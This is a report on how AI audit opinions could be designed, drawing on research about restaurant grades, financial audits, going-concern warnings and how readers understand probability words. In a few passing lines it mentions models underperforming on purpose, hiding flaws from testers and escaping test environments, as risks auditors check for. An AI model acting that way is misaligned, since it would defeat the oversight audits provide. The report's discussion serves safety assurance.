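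Some of this could be innocent. A restaurant that knows the rules may clean just enough to reach 90, and one that falls short can pay $142 an hour for a new inspection. But restaurants can't control their scores precisely enough to explain 703 against two. Inspectors have some choice over which violations to record and how many points to deduct, and one told a reporter that "it's a judgment call" whether to give a B for an 89. In Los Angeles, Jin and Leslie found that scores were spread smoothly before the cards were introduced and spiked sharply at 90 afterwards. They thought the most likely explanation was that inspectors overlooked a violation to help restaurants that would otherwise have barely missed an A.

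Los Angeles County tried to fix the problem in 2017. Inspectors deduct either 2 or 4 points for some violations, depending on how serious they judge them to be. Under the new rule, a restaurant loses an extra 3 points if it has two or more 4-point violations in one inspection. A restaurant with two such violations and no others would previously have scored 92 and received an A. It would now score 89 and receive a B. If the inspector recorded one of the violations as less serious, it would score 94.

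The county tried to make its letter grades stricter with a new rule, but some inspectors responded by recording less severe findings. *Making the Violation Fit the Punishment?* (Makofske, 2025) compared similar inspections in which the rule did and did not put the grade at stake. Inspectors became 46 per cent more likely to choose the smaller deduction when the grade was at stake. An earlier study of restaurant inspections, *Disclosure Policy Design and Regulatory Agent Behavior*, found that under-reporting of one class of violation reached 31 to 90 per cent in some cases when the violation was likely to affect the grade.

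Replacing the inspectors who are lenient near a grade boundary could backfire. Makofske found that the inspectors who responded most to the boundary seemed to be stricter in general, while others often chose the smaller deduction whether or not a grade depended on it. An audit firm that dismissed everyone with a suspicious number of narrow passes might lose the people who find the most problems.

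Bunching is likely to be worse in AI audits. Inspectors have a list of points for each violation, whereas an AI auditor often has to judge from scratch whether a weakness is serious. The auditee can also lose far more than a restaurant can. One partial remedy is to publish the measurements beside the grade, so that readers can see when a pass was narrow. Another is to have the testers record and sign their findings before a separate team turns them into a grade. Bigger steps between grades also give inspectors more reason to raise a score. Ho found that in Louisville a score of 85 earned an A and 84 a C, so one more point could lift a restaurant by two grades. The city had also lowered its mark for an A from 93 to 90 and then to 85 within a year, so an A no longer meant the same thing.

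### A certificate, a set of ratios and a report card

Existing AI schemes include all three forms. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, is pass/fail. The certificate covers a company's management system for AI, meaning its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and monitoring. The company chooses which activities the certificate covers and may leave out controls listed in the standard if it explains why. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate from Schellman.

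The certificate shows that the company has an organised way of managing AI risks, which could help the hospital and the retailer rule out vendors with no process at all. Neither could use it to choose a system, because it doesn't show how often a model fails.

An ISO auditor classifies each shortcoming as major or minor. The company must fix any major shortcoming before getting a certificate, but for a minor one it usually needs only an acceptable plan to fix it. The auditor therefore faces much the same choice as a Los Angeles restaurant inspector deciding whether to deduct 2 points or 4. A buyer sees only the certificate, so it can't tell a company with one minor shortcoming from one with twelve.

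New York City's Local Law 144, by contrast, has no pass mark. The law, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires employers who rely on automated tools to screen candidates to have an independent bias audit each year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75.

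The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish 0.75, or 0.4, and still comply. Many readers will apply the "four-fifths" rule of thumb from federal guidelines on hiring, under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Publishing a number without a pass mark leaves readers to choose their own threshold, which is easier for an employment lawyer than for a job applicant. A ratio of 0.75 is also much weaker evidence when it is based on 40 applicants than when it is based on 40,000.

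Few employers seem to publish anything. Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had student investigators check 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18, or about 5 per cent, and the required notices to candidates from 13. The rest didn't necessarily break the law, because the rule covers only tools that play a large enough part in the decision. Employers judge that for themselves, so an outsider can't tell whether an employer with no published audit doesn't need one or is ignoring the law.

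Official enforcement has done little to settle the matter. *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (Office of the New York State Comptroller, 2025) examined how the responsible city department enforced the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department had received only two complaints in two years, perhaps partly because the city's helpline often misrouted calls. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls didn't reach the right place.

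The theory of voluntary certification helps to explain these results. The audits are legally compulsory, but in practice an employer can avoid one by deciding that the law doesn't apply to it. Publishing an exact ratio is then unattractive, especially as a rejected candidate could cite it in a lawsuit. Requiring every large employer to state publicly whether it uses such a tool, and why it thinks an audit is or isn't necessary, would remove much of this choice while keeping the numbers. The results therefore don't necessarily show that New York should have used a pass mark.

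The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, publishes the AI Safety Index, which gives companies letter grades. A panel of outside experts grades them on public information and their answers to a survey. The index isn't an audit, because the panel can't inspect internal records or test the safeguards. But the panel grades companies even if they refuse to take part, so it doesn't need to flatter them.

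In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI both received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and five other companies a D or D-. The institute also published the scores behind the grades, which were 2.67 for Anthropic, 2.31 for OpenAI and 2.08 for Google DeepMind, on a scale like the one American schools use. The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI, which received the same grade, was therefore larger than the gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which received different grades. These small gaps may not mean much when experts are judging from partial information, and the much larger gap between the top three companies and the rest is more useful to readers.

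### One overall grade or a conclusion for each claim

An auditor who has chosen between pass/fail, grades and numbers must still decide whether to give one result for the whole developer or one for each claim. The AI Safety Index gives each company an overall grade and a grade in each of six areas. No company received higher than a D for its plans to keep control of AI much more capable than today's, though two received a C+ overall. The overall grades alone would not have shown that every company did badly in that area.

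An average can hide a bad result in one area when good results in others make up for it. Suppose an auditor scores two developers on the five safety commitments from the earlier example. One gets 20 for keeping test runs off the internet and 90 for everything else. The other gets 76 for everything. Both average 76, but only the first has a safeguard that hardly works. An auditor could let the lowest score decide the overall grade, but with many claims almost every developer would then fail, as happened to the platforms under the Digital Services Act.

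Separate conclusions for each claim also help different readers find what they need. A hospital can look up the claim about errors in patients' letters and ignore the one about biological weapons, while a regulator can connect a failed claim to a particular legal duty. The developer knows what to fix and can't hide a serious failure behind several easy successes.

There is still a good case for an overall conclusion. Few customers will read 20 separate conclusions, and a developer's marketing department will show them only the best three. Safeguards also depend on one another, and the auditor can judge how they fit together better than a reader with a list of passes.

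A list of passes can also look more reassuring than it should. If each of 20 favourable conclusions has an independent 95 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all are right is about 36 per cent. To reach 95 per cent for the whole list, the auditor would need to be about 99.7 per cent sure of each one. Twenty separate passes therefore don't amount to a conclusion that everything is in order.

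Separate conclusions are more useful to most outside readers, because no single threshold suits all of them. An overall conclusion makes most sense when it answers one question, such as whether a developer met its own conditions for releasing a model. The auditor can then say before the work begins which claims are essential, so that failing any of them rules out a favourable answer. If keeping test runs off the internet is one of those claims, a developer that scores 20 on it and 90 on the four others fails, and the report identifies that claim as the reason.

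## What readers do with audit opinions

An audit opinion is useful only if it helps readers make decisions. There is little evidence yet on whether opinions on AI systems do this, but financial audits have a long record. British law has required registered companies to have an annual audit since 1900, and the New York Stock Exchange has required audit opinions since the 1930s. Researchers can compare what auditors wrote with how investors responded, and with which companies later failed or had to correct their accounts.

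### A verdict that nearly every company gets

Most companies on large stock markets receive a standard clean opinion, as Minutti-Meza (2021) notes in *The art of conversation*, a review of research on audit reports. One respondent to a survey by CFA Institute (2011), a professional body for investment analysts, called opinions "almost invariably unqualified". The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) generally doesn't accept annual accounts with a qualified or adverse opinion, so companies have to correct their figures first.

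An audit opinion that almost every company gets is little help in choosing between them. If 98 per cent of companies have a clean opinion, an investor comparing ten of them will find ten clean opinions about 82 per cent of the time. The EU's platform audits have the opposite problem, because more than 80 per cent of their overall opinions are negative.

The audit may still be valuable, because the auditor may have made the company fix errors that readers never hear about. The same could happen with AI. If a regulator required a clean opinion before a release, developers would fix the problems that prevented one, and soon nearly every released model would have a clean opinion. The public would be safer, but a hospital choosing between two models would learn nothing from the opinions. It would learn more if each auditor also listed what the developer had to fix.

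### The expectation gap

Readers also misjudge how much assurance a clean opinion provides. Accountants use the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what readers expect of an audit and what it involves.

*Perceptions and misperceptions regarding the unqualified auditor's report* (Gray, Turner and colleagues, 2011) describes focus groups with chief financial officers, bankers, analysts, amateur investors and auditors. The bankers, analysts and investors valued the audit but didn't read the whole report. They checked whether the opinion was clean and whether one of the four biggest accounting firms had signed it, according to a university summary of the research, *Auditor's report needs significant changes* (Nealon, 2012). In CFA Institute's *Independent Auditor's Report Survey Results* (2010), one respondent said, "Clean vs. not clean. Otherwise, not important, since it is boilerplate."

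The focus groups didn't understand "reasonable assurance" well, and even the auditors were unsure what level of assurance the report conveyed. If a report didn't mention fraud, readers assumed the auditor had tested for it thoroughly, which the rules didn't require. *The Auditor's Reporting Model* (Church, Davis and McCracken, 2008) had found similar confusion in earlier research. In Minutti-Meza's summary, it concluded that the audit report has symbolic value but communicates little, although its standard wording makes any departure from a clean opinion easy to spot.

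Standard-setters have tried at least twice to remedy this by explaining the auditor's job in the report. Bédard, Coram and colleagues (2012) summarise the results in *Comment letter prepared in response to the IIASB Invitation to comment*. American auditors began to describe their responsibilities more fully in the late 1980s. Readers noticed the new wording, but it didn't change how likely they thought auditors were to detect fraud, and they came to see auditors as having less responsibility than before. A later international standard added more explanation and did even worse, according to studies that covered several countries and used several research methods.

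Bédard and colleagues suggest moving the standard explanations to a website and keeping statements specific to the audit, such as the level of assurance it achieved. They also favour putting the opinion first because many readers will look for little else, but they found only one experiment on that.

Buyers of AI may misread opinions even more often, because they have no practice reading them. Someone who assumes that an accountant looked for fraud will probably also assume that an AI auditor checked whether the model was underperforming on purpose. If the auditor didn't check, the report should say so beside the conclusion. A general paragraph on the limits of AI testing would probably work no better than the accountants' explanations did. Focus groups can't show how common such misunderstandings are, but they are good at revealing them, so an AI auditor would do well to try a draft on a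 few likely readers before publishing it.

### Going-concern warnings

An auditor who has substantial doubt that a company can stay in business, usually over the next year, adds a going-concern warning to the report. The opinion on the accounts can still be clean, so the warning works as an extra grade between "clean" and "adverse". It is also unusually easy to check, because readers can later see whether the company stayed in business.

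In a sample of 1,194 companies that received going-concern warnings between 1995 and 2006, Menon and Williams (2010), in *Investor Reaction to Going Concern Audit Reports*, found that share returns were worse than expected when the warning came out, which suggests that it gave investors bad news. Returns were worse still if the auditor cited trouble raising money, so investors seemed to learn from the auditor's reasons as well as from the warning itself. Institutional investors seemed to drive the reaction, since it was undetectable at companies in which they held few shares.

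But most warnings come out on the same day as the company's earnings, which are usually bad too. Myers, Shipman and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the market response to going concern modifications*, separated the reactions to each by looking at warnings published after the earnings. The extra reaction to the warning was statistically weak and much smaller than earlier research had suggested. Companies may be choosing to release the two together. Among newly warned companies that had changed their publication schedule, 86 per cent had announced earnings before the audit report the previous year and now released them with it.

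Other researchers still find an effect. Kaplan, Mowchan and Weisbrod (2014), in *Does Institutional Investor Behavior Influence the Market Reaction to Going Concern Audit Reports?*, compared companies that received a going concern warning with similarly distressed ones that didn't, and found that the warned companies had worse returns when the annual reports appeared. But truly similar companies are hard to find. When Myers and colleagues matched companies on profits, debt and other visible signs of distress, about 9.0 per cent of the warned ones went bankrupt, compared with 0.5 per cent of their matches. The auditors had evidently responded to problems that those figures didn't capture.

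Many investors also anticipate the warning. *Does the market know?*, another comparison with distressed companies, found that returns at the warned companies were 9.98 percentage points worse over the 30 days before the announcement. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, also increased their bets against these companies in the days before the warnings.

It is less clear whether investors react enough. In *The Going-Concern Market Anomaly*, Taffler, Kausar and Tan found that share prices drifted down a further 14 per cent in the year after a first warning. Bédard and colleagues cite other research that found that the drift in American prices depended on how researchers calculated normal returns, and that Australian prices showed no significant drift.

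The most likely explanation is that the warnings are accurate but appear after professional investors already know most of what is in them. They can still be useful to others. Minutti-Meza cites research in which adding going-concern warnings to statistical models improved their predictions of default.

A hospital buying an AI model has no earnings announcements or institutional investors to learn from, so an auditor's warning could give it much more new information than a going-concern warning gives a fund manager. But this would be harder to demonstrate, because OpenAI and Anthropic have no long record of daily share prices, and even the share price of a listed company such as Google reflects far more than the safety of its models. Researchers would have to look at slower and less public decisions, such as which contracts customers signed and what insurers charged.

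### How often the warnings are wrong

Going-concern warnings often seem to be wrong. *Audit Reporting for Going-Concern Uncertainty*, a research review by Carson, Fargher and colleagues (2013), reports that in American studies, roughly 80 to 90 per cent of warned companies did not fail in the following year, and 40 to 50 per cent of companies that went bankrupt had received no warning.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 companies will go bankrupt within a year. At these error rates, auditors would issue warnings for 50 of them, and 9 per cent of all the companies that received warnings would go bankrupt.

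| | Go bankrupt | Survive | Chance of bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warned | 50 | 506 | 9% |
| Not warned | 50 | 9,394 | 0.5% |

A company that receives a warning is about 17 times as likely to go bankrupt as one that doesn't, even though 506 of the 556 warned companies survived. A bank deciding whether to lend should care a great deal about the difference between a 0.5 and a 9 per cent chance of bankruptcy. Calling the 506 warnings "false" is a little unfair to the auditors, because a warning expresses doubt and doesn't predict failure. The absence of a warning is much less informative, because it lowers the chance of bankruptcy only from 1 per cent to 0.5.

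Nobody will be able to draw up a table like this for AI catastrophes. Even one would be too many, and collecting enough cases could take centuries. Suppose 20 frontier developers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. One would then happen about every 50 years, and the first five would take about 250 years. Even if auditors had warned about all five, that record would only just rule out luck, because auditors who warn about half of all cases would get five in a row about 3 per cent of the time.

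AI auditors need to be tested on events more frequent than catastrophes. They could predict how often outside testers will get past a particular safeguard in the next three months, or whether a second team will confirm a flaw. Repeated bad predictions would be a reason to doubt an auditor's judgment about catastrophes, though good ones wouldn't prove that judgment right.

### Warnings that change the outcome

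A going-concern warning might help to cause the failure it warns about. Under some loan agreements, receiving a warning puts the borrower in breach. The lender can then demand its money back or set harsher terms, and suppliers may start to insist on cash. Menon and Williams found that the market reacted worse to warnings when the company had such a loan agreement. If 5 of 100 warned companies would have failed anyway and the warning pushes another 4 into bankruptcy, the auditor appears to have been right about 9 companies instead of 5.

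The gap between 9.0 and 0.5 per cent doesn't show how often this happens, because auditors may have known about a broken loan agreement or a failed attempt to raise money. Myers and colleagues say their matching couldn't capture either.

A warning about an AI system will often prevent the harm it predicts. Suppose an auditor warns that a model can escape from its test environment, and the board delays the release until engineers have fixed the problem. Nothing bad happens, and critics call the warning a false alarm. An auditor whose warnings always led to repairs would have a record of predicting disasters that did not happen. It would be fairer to judge the warning by what the engineers found when they investigated.

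Some AI warnings could make the harm they describe more likely. If an auditor reports that a developer guards its model weights poorly, thieves can read the report too. Security researchers usually give a company a fixed time to repair a flaw before they publish the details. An AI auditor could do the same, as long as it publishes the opinion itself without delay. A customer or regulator can act on "the controls on model weights are inadequate" without knowing how to get past those controls.

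### Opinions on internal controls

The separate opinions on internal controls at larger American companies are the financial opinions closest to what AI auditors will give. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, requires these opinions and a yearly report on the controls from the company itself. A single "material weakness", a flaw that could reasonably let a material error through, leads to an adverse opinion.

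These opinions are supposed to give investors early notice that the accounts may be wrong. *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2011) tested whether they do, using companies that had later corrected, or "restated", their accounts and could be shown to have had weak controls when the errors occurred. Only 32.4 per cent had reported a material weakness at the time. The rest had told investors that their controls were effective, and the share that reported weaknesses fell over the years.

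That figure probably understates how many weaknesses auditors find, because an auditor who finds one can check the accounts more closely and prevent a restatement. Suppose auditors find the weaknesses at 100 of 200 companies with weak controls. Thanks to the extra checks, only 20 of those 100 later restate their accounts, compared with 42 of the 100 where auditors missed the weaknesses. A researcher who studies only the 62 companies that restated will find that 32 per cent had reported a weakness, although auditors found weaknesses at half of the 200. Rice and Weber acknowledge that their results may not apply to companies that never restate.

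Their findings on which companies fail to report weaknesses are harder to explain away. Companies were less likely to report an existing weakness if they needed outside capital, were larger, or paid their auditor more for non-audit services. They were more likely to report one if the auditor had put in more effort or if the auditor or management had recently changed. The incentive to overlook weaknesses evidently remains even when disclosure is required.

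Companies that honestly report weak controls may even fare worse than those that don't. *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*, from the American Accounting Association, describes a later study by Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu of 659 companies that restated their accounts. Only 134 had reported a material weakness beforehand. Of the other 525, 314 admitted when they restated that their controls had been weak. Yet the companies that had reported a weakness early were about 6 per cent more likely to face action by the SEC, 5 to 10 per cent more likely to face a class action, and 15 to 26 per cent more likely to lose a top executive.

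Companies that disclosed weaknesses early may simply have had worse problems, although the researchers controlled for the size and length of the misstatement, among other things. Their explanation is that a manager who has disclosed a weakness can't later claim not to have known about it. Weber said that penalising such companies is "certainly no way to encourage the candor the law envisions".

The same thing could easily happen to AI developers. If plaintiffs can use an auditor's adverse opinion on a safeguard as their main evidence, while a developer whose auditor found nothing can say it didn't know of any flaw, developers will want auditors who find little. Lawmakers could reduce that incentive by treating prompt disclosure and repair as a partial defence, and by penalising developers that missed flaws they should have found.

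The research also suggests checking AI auditors by reviewing every serious incident to see whether the last opinion mentioned the weakness involved. These reviews would overstate how much auditors miss, for the same reason that the study of restatements does. With so few developers, they would also provide case studies rather than statistics. Accountants can study restatements only because companies must correct false accounts, and AI reviews would similarly depend on a requirement for developers to report incidents. Britain is also extending disclosure about controls. Since January 2026, listed companies have had to state whether their material controls are effective, according to Perivan's *Shorter, sharper, more revealing*.

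### Adding explanation to the verdict

To make the verdict more informative, the focus groups suggested replacing pass/fail with grades. In a submission to the PCAOB, CFA Institute (2011) preferred to keep pass/fail, because investors can scan and compare it quickly, and to supplement it with further information.

Standard-setters chose the second course. Since 2013, auditors of the largest British listed companies have had to describe the biggest risks of error they faced and how they dealt with them. The international standards call these "key audit matters", and 67 jurisdictions had adopted the rules by January 2020. American auditors began to report similar "critical audit matters" in 2019. A typical British report contains three or four such matters, and an American one contains one or two. Unilever's auditor reported two for the 2019 accounts under the American rules and five under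 the international ones.

Minutti-Meza describes an experiment by Christensen, Glover and Wolfe (2014) in which amateur investors read a company's report. Some also read a paragraph in which the auditor discussed hard-to-value assets. These investors were more likely to change their investment decision than those who saw a standard audit report, and than those who read the same information elsewhere in the annual report, so the source of the information mattered as well as its content. The effect shrank when the auditor also explained how the issue had been resolved.

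Real markets have mostly not reacted to the 2013 rules. Gutierrez and colleagues (2018) compared British companies that had to follow the rules with smaller ones that didn't yet, for two years before and two years after the change. They found no added market reaction to the annual reports and no improvement in their measure of audit quality. Another team found that quality improved, but Gutierrez and colleagues couldn't reproduce some of its results, and other results depended on how the team calculated its measure and which years it included.

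In *Why are expanded audit reports not informative to investors?*, Lennox, Schmidt and Thompson (2022) tested three explanations for the lack of a reaction. The one that fitted best was that investors already knew about the risks, because companies had disclosed the vast majority of them in earlier annual reports, earnings announcements and conference calls. Investors weren't just slow to react, since no reaction appeared over longer periods either. Nor were the risks irrelevant, since they were related to how investors valued a company's earnings and assets. The sample was large enough to detect a price movement of about 0.19 per cent for each additional risk, so the researchers are unlikely to have missed an effect of any importance.

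The experiment and the market studies are compatible. Christensen and colleagues' participants had only the documents, while share prices reflect the views of professionals who had followed the company all year. The experiment shows that people respond to an auditor's explanation, and the market studies show that the explanations rarely contain anything new.

The rules help to keep new information out of audit reports. Auditors choose key audit matters from what they have already discussed with the board, and the international standard discourages them from publishing "original information" that the company hasn't already released. Auditors also gain little from being frank, since it doesn't raise their fees and may lead to a quarrel with the client or a lawsuit. In 2016 KPMG's report on Carillion, a large British contractor, listed revenue from construction contracts and the value of past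 acquisitions among its key matters. Those were the right areas to examine, but Minutti-Meza thinks the wording was unlikely to make investors examine them more closely. Carillion revealed severe problems in 2017 and then collapsed.

In some experiments, mock jurors held auditors less responsible for an error if the report had flagged the area in advance, which gives auditors a reason to flag as many areas as possible. In another, auditors who were going to report an estimate as a key matter proposed smaller corrections to it, as though disclosing the problem excused them from fixing it.

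Minutti-Meza describes one encouraging study, in which British borrowers got easier loan terms after auditors began issuing the new reports, especially if the auditor listed fewer risks. A bank negotiating a private loan can act on such details, much as an insurer could when setting a premium for an AI developer.

Key audit matters disappointed investors mainly because they repeated what investors already knew. AI audits don't have this problem, at least not yet, because customers can't already know what an auditor found in a developer's private logs. A rule against auditors giving original information, meaning facts the developer hasn't published, would remove this advantage. A standard for AI audits should therefore call for auditors to publish such facts, except for trade secrets and details that would help an attacker.

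It should also require auditors to state their results. A customer learns far more from "We tried 40 times to reach the internet from the test environment and succeeded twice" than from "we identified the isolation of test environments as a key risk and tested the related controls", and the two are about the same length. The Financial Reporting Council's *Extended auditors reports*, a review by Britain's audit regulator, found that investors broadly welcomed the few reports that gave the auditor's findings on each risk. Many were disappointed that auditors so rarely explained what had changed since the previous year.

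## Wording confidence so that readers understand it

Auditors who publish their findings have to tell readers how sure they are. Accountants do this with standard phrases, while intelligence agencies and climate scientists use agreed words for probability. Researchers have tested both on readers, and many readers misunderstood them.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

In 1997, international standard-setters proposed that readers should infer how much assurance a report gives partly from its description of the auditor's work. *Understanding assurance services reports* (Roebuck, Simnett and Ho, 2000) tested this on shareholders, varying how much work the report described and whether it concerned past information or a forecast. Shareholders saw more assurance in reports on past information, but describing more work made no difference. Readers may therefore miss the differences between the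 AI Assurance Levels, which lie largely in the work the auditor does. For example, a buyer who reads that an auditor spent three weeks testing a model through its API may not realise how much less that shows than months inside the company.

The negative wording used for limited assurance, "nothing came to our attention", has done somewhat better. Hasan, Roebuck and Simnett (2003), in *An investigation of alternative report formats for communicating moderate levels of assurance*, studied how 792 shareholders understood a traditional high-assurance report and four kinds of moderate-assurance report: one with the negative wording, one with a positive conclusion, one with a positive conclusion and a paragraph on its limitations, and one with an opinion on the procedures alone. Shareholders generally saw less assurance in the moderate reports, including the one with the negative wording, according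 to a summary in Sheldon and Jenkins's (2020) paper on environmental reports, *The influence of firm performance and (level of) assurance on the believability*. But the negative wording did not differ significantly from a plain positive conclusion, so the double negative may be awkward without giving readers much extra warning.

Directly comparing the two levels of assurance helps readers more. *Do Contrasting Statements Improve Users' Understanding of Different Assurance Levels* (Low and Boo, 2012) tested this with limited and reasonable assurance reports. When neither report compared its evidence and assurance with the other level's, readers could not tell the levels apart. When only the limited assurance report did, as the rules then required, better-informed readers could tell them apart but others couldn't. Both groups could when both reports made the comparison.

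Newer experiments on sustainability reports have produced some odd results. *The Influence of Sustainability Assurance Report Level and Format on Investor Judgments* (Janvrin, Dilla and colleagues, 2017) found that amateur investors thought limited assurance was a higher level than reasonable assurance. Sheldon and Jenkins asked 153 Americans to judge a fictional drinks company's report on its greenhouse gas emissions. On a scale from -3 to +3, average believability was 1.77 with either no assurance or limited assurance, and 1.80 with reasonable assurance.

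The averages don't show that assurance affected good and bad news differently. When the company's emissions were better than the industry average, limited assurance raised believability from 1.44 to 2.08. Reasonable assurance raised it only to 1.65, which could have been chance. That last group had only 18 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Still, if readers find limited assurance just as convincing, a company with good news has little reason to pay for the extra work of reasonable assurance.

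*Managing Expectations* (Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues, 2025) compared 110 experienced auditors with 117 MBA students, who stood in for readers. Participants read a fictional electronics company's account of its water use, with either a limited or a reasonable assurance report, and rated their confidence in the account from 1 to 11.

| | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
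| Auditors | 5.80 | 7.52 | 1.72 |
| MBA students | 6.49 | 7.38 | 0.89 |

The students knew that limited assurance was weaker, but they adjusted their confidence only about half as much as the auditors did. The gap may be wider in practice, because the researchers quizzed participants on the assurance level and made them try again if they got it wrong. The auditors' ratings are only a benchmark, though. Pillsbury points out in *Limited Assurance Engagements* that accountants can't quantify how much assurance they intend a limited report to convey, so nobody can show that 5.80 is the right rating.

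An AI auditor should include a concrete comparison with another audit level in every report, whatever the level of the audit. At AAL-1, for example, the auditor could write, "We did not repeat the company's own tests or check its release records. An audit at the next level would have done both."

### Words for probability

In March 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia within the year was a "serious possibility". A few days later, a senior State Department official asked what odds they had in mind, as Sherman Kent recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). Kent, who helped to run the CIA office responsible, had meant about 65 per cent. His colleagues gave figures from 20 to 80 per cent, according to an account quoted in *How likely is "likely"?* (Collins, 2018). Members of an audit team could easily agree on a phrase like this while meaning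 different probabilities. To check, each member could privately write down a number before the team publishes the phrase.

Intelligence agencies and climate scientists have adopted official scales that match words to probabilities. *Analytic Standards* (ICD 203, 2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets seven bands, from "almost no chance" (1 to 5 per cent) to "almost certain" (95 to 99 per cent). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, also uses seven terms, from "exceptionally unlikely" (below 1 per cent) to "virtually certain" (above 99 per cent).

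*Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) reports a test of the panel's scale of probability phrases on 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois. The volunteers read 13 sentences from the panel's 2007 report, some slightly altered, and estimated the probability its authors meant. Some volunteers saw only the words, others could click a button to open the official table, and the rest saw a range printed beside each phrase, such as "very likely (greater than 90%)". The last two columns below give the median estimates without and with a printed range.

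| Phrase | US intelligence | Climate panel | Readers, no printed range | Readers, printed range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 80–95% | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

The two official scales define the same terms differently. A 15 per cent risk is "very unlikely" on the American intelligence scale but only "unlikely" on the climate science scale. Readers who saw no printed range differed even more in how they understood the terms. Their median estimate for "very unlikely" was the same as for "unlikely", and a quarter of them put "very likely" below 70 per cent.

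Access to the official table helped only slightly. Printing the range in the sentence cut the share of estimates outside the panel's definitions from 53 to 41 per cent, a useful but partial improvement. Printing a narrower range for "very likely" also shrank the span of values that readers considered possible, from 23 percentage points to 11.

*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) also found that readers placed the probabilities closer to 50 per cent than the panel intended, in every sample across 24 countries and 17 languages. Printing the numerical ranges helped. It doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme terms, according to Fordham Now, the news site of Budescu's university. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) also recommends redefining the terms to match ordinary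 usage. Definitions based on American readers' usage matched about 40 per cent of Australian and British readings, while the panel's own definitions matched 26 per cent.

The extreme terms on the official scales matter most for AI catastrophes, but they are too coarse. "Exceptionally unlikely" covers both a 1 in 200 chance and a 1 in a billion chance. An annual risk of 1 in 200 means about a 22 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe within 50 years, while an annual risk of 1 in a million means about a 0.005 per cent chance. METR's "very low but not negligible" could describe either. A reviewer who can't give a precise figure could still tell readers much more by writing "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 a year".

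A wide numerical range can show that experts disagree or that the sources of uncertainty are hard to measure, which is partly why the climate panel chose words instead. The range also shows readers how far the disagreement extends. This answers the usual objection that numbers look more precise than the evidence behind them. A better objection is that a number is useless if nobody knows what event it refers to. Budescu, Broomell and Por give the example of a "large abrupt transition" in ocean circulation, which readers may interpret differently even if they agree on the odds. "Catastrophe" and "meaningful help with a cyberattack" have the same problem, so an auditor should define the event before estimating its probability.

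### Likelihood and confidence

Two auditors can give the same likelihood, but the one with more evidence has reason to be more confident in it. For example, two auditors might each estimate a 10 per cent chance that an attack on a filter will succeed, the first after seeing 100 successes in 1,000 attempts and the second after seeing one success in ten. If the next attack succeeds, the first auditor's observed rate rises only to 10.1 per cent, while the second's rises to 18 per cent.

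In everyday language, confidence can mean likelihood. Saylor Academy's *Looking at the Fine Print* gives the example "I am highly confident that New England will win the Super Bowl". To avoid this confusion, ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. An AI auditor could follow the same rule: "An outsider is unlikely (10 to 20 per cent) to get past the filter this year. Our confidence in this estimate is low, because we tested only attacks in English."

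Confidence levels can be uninformative even when they are stated in a separate sentence. A research note from the US National Intelligence University (NIU, 2024), based on information up to April 2019, reviewed how intelligence agencies used them. It found that the standards had never defined the levels, that agencies used different criteria, and that analysts seemed to choose "moderate" for most reports. A rating that is nearly always "moderate" gives readers little information, as does an audit opinion that is nearly always clean.

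NIU also gives the example of analysts who say that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow, but that they have low confidence in that judgment. This makes no sense, because analysts with poor evidence have no basis for being almost certain. An AI auditor would make the same mistake by writing that a model almost certainly can't escape its test environment, with low confidence because half the logs were missing. A long record of similar systems could justify such an extreme estimate, but frontier models have no such record.

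The phrase "no evidence that" is worse than a statement of likelihood or confidence because it gives neither. Readers learn that a search found nothing, but they have to guess how good the search was. An auditor could truthfully write "no evidence" whether the search would catch nine flaws in ten or only one in ten.

An auditor can estimate how well a search detects flaws by having a colleague plant known flaws and counting how many the testers find. If they find 18 out of 20, the auditor can publish that figure beside the conclusion. It will probably overstate the search's success rate, because planted flaws may be easier to find than ones that a model has learned to hide, but publishing it is better than leaving readers to guess.

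### What "we found no failures" means

Confidence based on test results is easier to express as a number. If a system fails with probability *p* on each independent test, the chance of no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When no failures are seen, the usual upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5 per cent. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is roughly 3 divided by *n*, a shortcut called the rule of three.

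| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | 0.0001%, or 1 in a million |

After 300 clean tests, a failure rate above 1 per cent is hard to believe, because a system that bad would produce such a run less than 5 per cent of the time. The run doesn't show that the rate is zero, or even close to it. A model that handles a million requests a day could pass 3,000 tests and still fail 1,000 times a day. One failure in the 300 tests would have raised the upper bound from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent, so "no failures" and "one failure" support fairly similar conclusions, although they sound very different.

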